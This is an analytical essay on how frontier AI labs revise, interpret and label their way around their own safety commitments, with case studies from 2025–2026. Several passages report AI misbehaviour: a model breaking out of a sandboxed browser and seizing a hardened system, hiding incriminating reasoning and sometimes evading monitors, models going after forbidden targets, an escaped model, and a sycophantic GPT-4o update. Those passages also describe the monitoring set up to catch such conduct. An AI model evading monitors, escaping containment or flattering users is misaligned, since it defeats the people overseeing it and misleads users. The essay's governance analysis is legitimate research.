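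Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, in which case it would use its best judgement. A rival that keeps its safeguards secret can therefore make Anthropic's promise to delay harder to trigger, even if those safeguards are excellent.

Anthropic added in April that it might pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November. The freedom to pause can protect the public, but it isn't a commitment others can rely on.

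### Why Anthropic dropped its earlier promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. If the company could not build those safeguards in time, it would have to stop. Version 3.0 removed this commitment in February 2026.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already had an exception. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception to apply whenever another developer had passed, or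 was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

The burden of proof changed again with version 3.0. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them only with evidence that a rival's were worse. It now starts with less demanding safeguards and must do more only if there is evidence that it has a clear lead or that rivals have good safeguards. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the policy therefore now favours lighter safeguards instead of stricter ones.

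Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately can't achieve what they could together. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

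The announcement of version 3.0 gave further reasons. Anthropic had found its thresholds ambiguous in practice. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND describing the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

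Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated AI research, for example, its own plans include ambitious security projects, detailed records of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and include that developers make a strong argument that even people backed by the most powerful governments wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own.

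Williams and Freund compare three choices that Anthropic faced if it couldn't meet its old commitments. It could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment but use the exception that applied when rivals were careless, or openly drop the commitment. They prefer the last option, arguing that using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to describe the added risk as small even when it wasn't. They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

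Anthropic amended its policy instead of relying on a competitor clause. The amendment brought immediate publicity, and Williams and Freund note that some people lost trust in the company's commitments. But the competitor clause would have required a new argument each time Anthropic used it, a campaign for regulation, and a defense of doubtful claims about its rivals. Because the amendment avoided these burdens, Anthropic's choice is weak evidence about its motive.

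The timing makes one part of the change look less innocent. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for more capable models rather than rely on doubtful threshold findings. Version 3.0 expanded this kind of reporting, which preserved some of the analysis, but dropped the requirement to show that risks were acceptable.

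Any later amendment follows the same procedure, in which the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it and the board decides after consulting the Trust. The board doesn't need the Trust's approval, even to change the rule that requires the Trust to approve certain risk reports. The policy sets no test that an amendment must pass. Anthropic must record the changes and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a weaker rule and start using it on the same day.

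Some amendments are minor or fix real problems. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, and the breach was trivial, but the extension also made later breaches less likely even if the company worked no faster.

### OpenAI's four conditions

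OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause that can lower existing safeguards. OpenAI added it in April 2025, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief. The clause becomes available when another developer's model reaches a capability that OpenAI rates as high or critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models if it meets four conditions:

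- It assesses that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support the claim that they are more protective.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews evidence about models and recommends which safeguards they need. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group gives safety staff a formal role, but it isn't an outside authority like the official who grants a waiver. At Anthropic, by contrast, two bodies above management must approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

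OpenAI's competitor clause is harder to use because the company must publicly acknowledge the change, which outsiders could then challenge. OpenAI would avoid that announcement if it found that the model hadn't reached a capability threshold. If the test results were ambiguous, OpenAI could have a reason to prefer that finding even when the competitor clause described the situation more accurately.

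The third condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival, but OpenAI could come close. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 90 and the rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. Whether that drop would also satisfy the first condition depends on what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk.

### How Google DeepMind and Meta set their baselines

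In February 2025, Google DeepMind stated that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which made its competitor clause unusually broad. It removed that sentence in September. But Williams and colleagues report that the September version still allowed it to adjust security levels when a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

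This version is narrower because it concerns security, mainly protecting a model from theft. The argument is also stronger for security than for other safeguards, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if a similar one is already available to download. But the two models must be similar in the ways that matter to an attacker, and a few general benchmarks may not show whether they are.

Meta built its comparison into the capability threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a specific kind of attack, meaning that the attack wouldn't happen without that particular model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test.

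Meta can therefore benefit from a rival's release without making an exception to its rules. Suppose Meta's model and a competitor's could each help someone carry out the same attack. Neither would be uniquely necessary, so Meta could conclude that its model was below the threshold, even if it helped an attacker a great deal. If every developer used this definition, each could cite another's model, and none of their models would reach the threshold.

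Microsoft and Amazon used similar but less explicit baselines. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research and tools. Neither wording necessarily means the company would weaken its safeguards after a rival's release.

### Why claims about marginal risk are hard to verify

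Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. They support measuring marginal risk in general. For example, a company might reasonably ask how much more a novice can do with a new model than with a search engine or a model from 2023. But they object to baselines that move when competitors behave badly.

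To use a competitor clause properly, a company needs to know three things, and it could be wrong about any of them: that the rival's model has reached the relevant capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies often struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed them. A rival's public test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. A company that overestimates a rival's model may wrongly conclude that a dangerous capability is already available.

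Safeguards are harder to compare because companies keep some of them confidential. A company can test whether a rival's model refuses misuse, but it can't see all of the rival's pre-release checks or how the rival monitors use of the model. Two companies may also achieve similar protection in different ways. A company that misjudges a rival's safeguards would usually underestimate them, and that mistake would let it claim an exception.

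The last step requires a forecast about the whole industry. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from mistakes, such as dangerous medical advice, probably grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its model seriously harms 3 per million each year, while a careful company has 100 million users and its model seriously harms 1 per million. Together, the two models harm 130 people a year. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the other's level, the total rises to 330, even though neither model is more dangerous than the worst one already on sale.

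Deliberate misuse can also increase when a second model becomes available, because the two models may have slightly different strengths that an attacker could combine to do something neither could do alone. A company that compares only the models' overall scores would miss this risk.

A limit on each increase in risk doesn't limit the total, because small increases can add up even if each company judges its own contribution accurately. As a hypothetical example, if ten successive decisions each raised total risk by 5%, and each company compared the risk only with the latest level, the total would be 63% higher after the tenth. Standards could also fall suddenly if one developer's release allowed several others to relax their safeguards at once.

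Other industries rarely allow this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Virus research is a closer parallel to the AI clauses, since one more laboratory may add little risk if many already study the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and none can decide alone that its safeguards are unnecessary.

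### When one company's restraint may not help

The companies' best reply is that attackers can choose among models. If two models can help equally with a biological weapon and only one has good filters, a determined attacker will use the other. The careful company then bears the burden of its safeguards, which only slightly inconvenience the attacker. OpenAI argues that another developer's weak safeguards limit how much OpenAI can reduce the risk, and Anthropic made a similar argument for its 2024 exception.

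This is a good argument when the alternative is as capable, as easy to obtain and as hard to trace. It is less convincing when the careful company's model is better or easier to use. It also does little to justify weaker safeguards against accidents, because people harmed by one company's model are no safer if another company's model is worse.

Anthropic's argument about pausing is somewhat different, because a pause affects who leads the industry as well as which model an attacker can use. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think Anthropic should therefore do more to promote strong regulation. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing as much about their risks.

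The effect of one company's restraint depends partly on whether others imitate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that they often do. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This evidence is anecdotal, and Amodei has a stake in the answer. But if he is right, a strict commitment can reduce risk at other companies too, and an analysis that counts only Anthropic's own models will underestimate the commitment's value.

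Amodei argues that companies need to slow down, but he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are compatible if restraint hurts a company more the longer it lasts. A short delay might influence competitors without giving up the lead, whereas a long one could leave the company with little influence. Anthropic's promises to delay, however, depend on rivals' progress and safeguards rather than on the length of the delay.

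### Separate documents for legal duties

In May 2026, OpenAI published another set of commitments, the Frontier Governance Framework, which is written for its legal duties and is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Microsoft published a different safety framework under the same name in 2025.

Anthropic makes a similar division. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements such as those in SB 53. Anthropic notes that the voluntary policy may also serve some regulatory requirements, but it uses separate documents where the law goes further or differs. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than the legal one.

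Companies can have practical reasons to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the document a law requires. The law may cover less extreme events than the company's own policy, or require details that would distract from its main safety plans. Companies might also make fewer ambitious promises if a regulator could fine them for missing any of them. A voluntary document lets them try something difficult and admit failure.

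The division can give a company another way to exempt itself, however, because the company chooses which promises to put in the legally binding document. Suppose it promises outside tests of every major model in its voluntary policy, but only internal tests in its compliance framework. If it later skips the outside tests, it may have broken its own policy without breaking SB 53. It could still face criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled customers or investors, but the state would have a weaker case than if the promise had been in the compliance framework.

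A company may also find it easier to amend a voluntary policy that is legally separate from the framework SB 53 requires. The law's duty to publish and justify material changes applies to the required framework, so the company decides how much notice to give of changes to the separate policy, as Anthropic does in its own amendment rule. Anyone disputing compliance would first have to establish which document contains the relevant promise, and the company could have reason to argue for the weaker one.

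Having two documents isn't evidence that either company has done this. It would be more telling if a company moved an existing promise from the binding document to the voluntary one shortly before having to keep it. A company that copied its most important voluntary promises into the binding document would be giving up this option.

A company might be unable to use a competitor clause in Europe even if its voluntary policy contains one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare security risks with those of openly available models, but it is less clear whether they can do the same for safety risks.

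### How the written policies score

A study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve of these frameworks between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practice found in each area would have scored only 52%. A common weakness was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which makes it hard to prove that a company has exceeded its own limit.

The scores rate companies' written policies against standards from established safety-critical industries. They don't measure whether the companies behaved safely, so a cautious company with a badly written policy could score low. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

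The table lists the main exception paths in the four companies' policies. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reflect their 2025 frameworks.

| Path | Who decides | Evidence needed | Disclosure | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finds the risk acceptable without relying on marginal risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own risk assessment | Risk report, usually redacted | Until a later assessment changes the finding |
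| Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk | The same two, plus the board and the Trust | Comparison with rivals and an account of the benefits | Risk report, usually redacted | Until a later assessment changes the finding |
| Anthropic finds that neither promise to delay applies | No separate approval required | Lack of sufficiently strong evidence about rivals | No separate announcement required | Until the evidence or the rivals change |
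| Anthropic amends its policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | No set test | New text and a list of changes by the effective date | Until the next amendment |
| OpenAI lowers safeguards after a rival's release | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A rival's weaker safeguards and no meaningful increase in overall risk | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | No fixed end |
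| Google DeepMind adjusts a security level | The company | Similar public models with weaker security | None specified in the clause | No fixed end |
| Meta finds that a model doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack | The company | Other ways to carry out the same attack | None specified in the definition | As long as the alternatives exist |
| A company keeps a promise out of its legal framework | The company | None, if the law doesn't require the promise | Readers have to compare the two documents | Until the company or the law changes |

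## What labs did when a requirement came due

A written exception doesn't show how a company will behave when a safeguard is about to delay its work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each publicly faced that situation since early 2025. They usually chose an option that they controlled and that let the work go ahead, although OpenAI accepted a costly delay in August 2026.

### Anthropic narrows a security standard

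In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Under its policy, that uncertainty was enough to require a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard had two parts, one covering misuse by customers and the other covering theft of the model's weights.

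The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On May 14, Anthropic extended the exclusion to any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

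Before May 14, Anthropic's standard covered an engineer who maintained the servers that run Claude and tried to sell a copy of it to criminals. After that date, the standard no longer covered such an engineer, but it still covered a receptionist who tried the same thing.

Anthropic had several other paths open to it under version 2.1:

| Path | What Anthropic would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | Protect the weights against nearly all of its own staff |
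| Finding the model below the threshold | Make a positive case that Opus 4 was far enough from it |
| Interim measures | Provide the same assurance by faster or simpler means, such as an isolated network for the weights |
| Competitor clause | Show that a rival was passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards, admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Amendment | Get the board's approval after consulting the Trust, and publish the new text before it took effect |
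| Stopping | Delete the weights and pause the training of comparable models |

Amending the requirement was probably the easiest of these options, since it needed no evidence about Opus 4 or about rivals. Guarding against staff with privileged access can mean having a second person check every command an engineer runs, which slows research. It is unclear how much of this burden the amendment avoided, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate.

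Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the company's technical reason in its change log. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little to the risk. Anthropic also argued that the danger from automated AI research came mainly from a model sabotaging the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

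Critics replied that a model stolen for commercial reasons could spread to people with worse intentions. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company with weak defenses against insiders may also be vulnerable to them.

Anthropic did build substantial protections. In its announcement, it described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, which also makes theft by an insider harder. Another control limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, giving the security team time to notice.

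Anthropic also activated ASL-3 before it had determined that Opus 4 needed it, and described this as a proactive choice. That counts only slightly in its favour, because its policy already required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

Later that year, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that espionage teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract Claude's weights from their own data centres, where Anthropic runs its models. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, first replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment, then pointed to the May 14 amendment as the answer to Habryka's concerns. Another member of Anthropic's staff agreed that the threat was out of scope, reading "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access.

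Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and others he consulted had expected 50 to 100. The staff member doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but promised to push for clearer wording. Anthropic had called the amendment a "minor revision" to a footnote when describing it on its website. A few months later, its staff used that footnote to answer a charge that the company had broken its policy.

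It was also the second amendment that spring to remove a duty Opus 4 would have brought closer. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise on March 31, about seven weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Anthropic had also removed a requirement in 2024, when it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been built to show the sixfold safety margin its policy called for. It removed the fixed margin in the same update, explaining that the science of testing couldn't yet support a precise number.

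### Revising the threshold for automated research

Anthropic's later amendments concern the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that stronger safeguards are needed. Version 3.0 of its policy described this as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling either in the pace at which AI capabilities improve or in researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it had meant the pace of capability improvement.

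The chosen meaning sets a higher bar. Even if AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, progress may not double, because experiments also need computing power. On its website, Anthropic presents the change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy's substance. It is a little franker in the policy's change log, where it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent.

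In July, version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the revisions were attempts to define a threshold that "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That is believable, since nobody has measured runaway self-improvement before. But both revisions settled a doubt in a way that made the threshold harder to reach. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, both would have raised the threshold a quarter of the time, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. A long run of clarifications that all raised it would be harder to attribute to chance.

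Anthropic seems to have gained little from the revisions. Crossing the threshold could have made an outside review mandatory, but Anthropic arranged reviews by METR anyway. It also announced in November that it had met the threshold, which suggests it wasn't determined to avoid that finding.

### OpenAI's reading of its own safeguards rule

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said that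 OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore broken its own framework and California's SB 53.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained in the model's safety report what it had meant. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It could instead have added the safeguards, delayed the release until they were ready, or amended the framework first.

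Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. But long before the release, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 rewrite, had listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for high cyber capability and added that they might apply only alongside long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore didn't invent the ambiguity in February, but it had months to remove it and did so only when one reading would have delayed a product.

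After deciding what the rule meant, OpenAI also decided whether the model fell under it. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

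OpenAI's interpretation may have spared it less work than the dispute suggests. According to the same commentary, OpenAI could cite a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that the model was safe from misalignment. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have complied by making that argument in a formal safeguards report. It would then have had to write and defend the report, but perhaps not build anything new.

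The possible fine gave OpenAI little reason to wait. If each week of delay cost $5 million, an invented figure, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would equal less than a day and a half of delay. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law would have done more harm, by damaging its reputation. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing such laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. That left no official ruling on which of the two readings was correct, so other developers had no guidance on how much a company can decide through its own interpretation of the law.

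### "Experimental" and "not frontier"

A company can also avoid a duty by what it calls a release. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" version without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. Google said it had tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a first version of the card about three weeks after the release.

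OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its name for the safety report published with a model. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate system card.

Each company could have published its safety document on the day of release or delayed its model until the document was ready. The labels did not change what the public could do with the models. Google's label let it publish the evidence later, and OpenAI's meant it did not need a separate document. Critics of Google's delay argued that people need safety information when they start using a model, whatever the developer calls it.

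OpenAI had the better argument based on the framework's wording. The framework applied to "every frontier model" and gave the reasoning models o1 and o3 as examples, whereas GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model that didn't reason at length before answering. The framework also promised to publish results only for "major deployments". But OpenAI decided which models were frontier models and which deployments were major, so outsiders had no fixed test to apply.

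Speed was valuable to the companies that spring. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes an OpenAI employee boasting that an update to GPT-4o was the quickest yet. Days later, OpenAI withdrew the recent updates because they made the model agree with almost anything users said. Writing up test results takes far less time than building safeguards, but even a week can matter to a company working at that pace.

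SB 53 has since made the label "not frontier" less useful, because a developer can't use it to avoid the law's release report for a model above the computing threshold. Calling a model "experimental" might still help a company claim the law's exclusion for development and evaluation, but that claim would be hard to justify for a release open to millions of people.

### OpenAI accepts a delay for GPT-6 Astra

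On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

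Further tests supported the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra breaking out of a protected browser and running commands on the underlying computer. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. During one test, it used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI had recently paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part, so the Critical rating was not the only reason for it. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until August 28.

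New monitoring requires extra computing power on an ongoing basis. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that review its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation a model uses when it runs) being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", but the share of OpenAI's total computing power is lower. For example, if the monitored work used 30% of that total, monitoring it would take another 6%.

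OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first announcement. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws.

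OpenAI had less demanding options, at least in principle. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems and to working "without human intervention", and a company determined to avoid the rating could have disputed either phrase. OpenAI's competitor clause would have been harder to use, since it depends on a rival's model being as capable and less protected. None of OpenAI's announcements between August 7 and September 3 claimed this or relied on the clause.

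The framework also left OpenAI considerable freedom on the strict path. The 2025 version did not yet specify which safeguards a Critical model would need, so OpenAI chose them in August and judged for itself that they were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the framework required the slowdown, and that this was possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework again, which could turn the August measures into fixed requirements.

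Some of the new safeguards may be weaker than their cost suggests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, the older model went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

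GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful comparison because the company, the framework and the type of risk were the same. OpenAI chose the reading that required less in February, but made the finding that required more in August. Astra was much more dangerous, which may be the whole explanation. But the breach had also changed the consequences of each choice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model that escaped and so had not been monitoring it. A second escape after a generous self-assessment would have been far more embarrassing, and OpenAI needed to secure its own research systems in any case. The cost formula therefore implies a stricter choice in August even if nobody at OpenAI had become more cautious.

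### METR checks Anthropic's low-risk findings

Companies can avoid the need for an exemption by finding that a model's risk is low. Outsiders usually don't dispute such a finding because they rarely see the evidence behind it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an exception.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that always chose the most convenient finding would have kept the rating at "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its case on eight claims. The first was that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and others concerned the models' alignment and the company's ability to catch harmful behaviour.

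In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

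The finding was therefore probably right, but for a reason that may not last. A low rating based on limited capabilities needs new evidence each time the models improve, unlike one based on good safeguards, which can still hold for a more capable model.

This was a fairly light check, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In its November review, METR doubted that the models were still below the automated-research threshold. That review used a lot more private information, but METR still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

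METR's review of the February report had been the most critical. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, which took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to its public report. METR has now examined three sections of Anthropic's reports and found a significant weakness in each, though it still agreed in the two later ones that the risk was low. Three reviews of one company can't show how often such findings are wrong, but they suggest that a company's conclusion can be right even when its argument is weak, and that people who read only the public version will struggle to tell.

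### Counting the choices

The table counts each amendment separately and leaves out the 2024 change.

| Date | Requirement | Path taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic defines its next level's tests in advance | Amendment | Anthropic dropped the promise |
| March 2025 | Google documents Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Experimental" label | Document came about three weeks late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI documents GPT-4.1 | "Not frontier" label | No separate document |
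| May 2025 | Anthropic protects weights from insiders | Amendment | Opus 4 released under a narrower standard |
| February 2026 | OpenAI adds misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex | Interpretation | Model released without them |
| April 2026 | Anthropic applies its automated-research threshold | Amendment | More demanding definition |
| July 2026 | Anthropic applies the same threshold | Amendment | Definition narrowed again |
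| August–September 2026 | OpenAI safeguards a Critical cyber model | Compliance | Delay, monitoring costs and limited access |

Companies amended the rule four times, relied on a label twice, interpreted the wording in their favour once and complied once. No company used a competitor clause, although companies and critics have argued about those clauses more than about labels or footnotes. These counts are consistent with the cost formula, because amending a rule or interpreting it favourably requires no evidence about rivals.

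But eight choices by three companies are a poor basis for a percentage, and the choices aren't independent. Anthropic made all four amendments, two of them to the same definition. It also publishes marked-up versions of its policy, which makes its changes unusually easy to find, so a count like this can overstate how often it amends its rules compared with less open companies.

The selection is skewed in other ways too. Labels and interpretations enter the record when somebody complains, while companies have every reason to publicise restraint that required a sacrifice. A finding that a model is just below a threshold may never become public. Since that is often the least burdensome option, the table probably misses the most common form of exemption shopping. It probably also misses many occasions when a company met its requirements without attracting attention.

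The cases show that companies use lighter paths and can usually take one without an outsider's permission, but they can't show why companies do so. Anthropic's argument about insiders might be both correct and convenient, and the people who made it might have sincerely believed it. To tell whether the argument or convenience led to the change, an investigator would need to know whether Anthropic would have made the same change with no release approaching.

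The dates of internal documents could help. If Anthropic's security team had proposed the insider exclusion in January 2025, before anyone knew how capable Opus 4 would be, the technical reason would look like the real one. A first draft written in May, after an internal check had found that the company couldn't meet the old standard, would suggest otherwise. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the equivalent evidence would be a message or memo, written before the model's cyber tests, that showed how OpenAI's staff understood the safeguards rule at the time.

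## Designing exceptions that are harder to shop

Legislators can make exemption shopping less attractive without knowing why any particular company chose a lighter path. They can change the difference in burden between paths. Raising the burden of one path often just sends companies to the next lightest, so the more promising remedies narrow the gaps between paths or stop companies from switching when it suits them. Most of these remedies come from outside AI.

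### Counting two offerings as one

When a US company uses two securities exemptions close together, the SEC's integration rule, Rule 152, can treat seemingly separate sales as a single offering, which must then qualify for an exemption as a whole. The law firm Carter Ledyard explains that the company can lose the exemptions it relied on because each has different conditions.

A start-up might sell shares privately to 30 non-accredited investors under Rule 506(b) while advertising another sale online under Rule 506(c). If the two sales count as one offering, the advertising breaks the conditions of 506(b), and selling to the 30 investors breaks those of 506(c). The start-up then has no exemption for either sale, and its investors can demand their money back.

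The SEC rewrote the rule in 2020, and the Federal Register (2021) published the new version the following January. It has a general principle and, as the law firm O'Melveny explains, four safe harbours, which are situations where a company can be sure that its offerings won't count as a single offering. Under the general principle, the company has to show from the facts that it registered each offering or had an exemption for it. If the exemption bans advertising, the company also needs a reasonable belief that it either didn't find each buyer through advertising or already had a substantive relationship with them.

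One safe harbour covers offerings more than 30 days apart. According to another law firm, BCLP, a company that moves from an advertised offering to a private one must still meet the condition about its buyers. Moving the other way is easier, and the SEC's *Intrastate Offering Exemptions* lists a safe harbour for an advertised offering that starts after any earlier offering has ended. This difference makes sense because advertising can attract strangers whom the company then steers into a private sale meant for people it knows.

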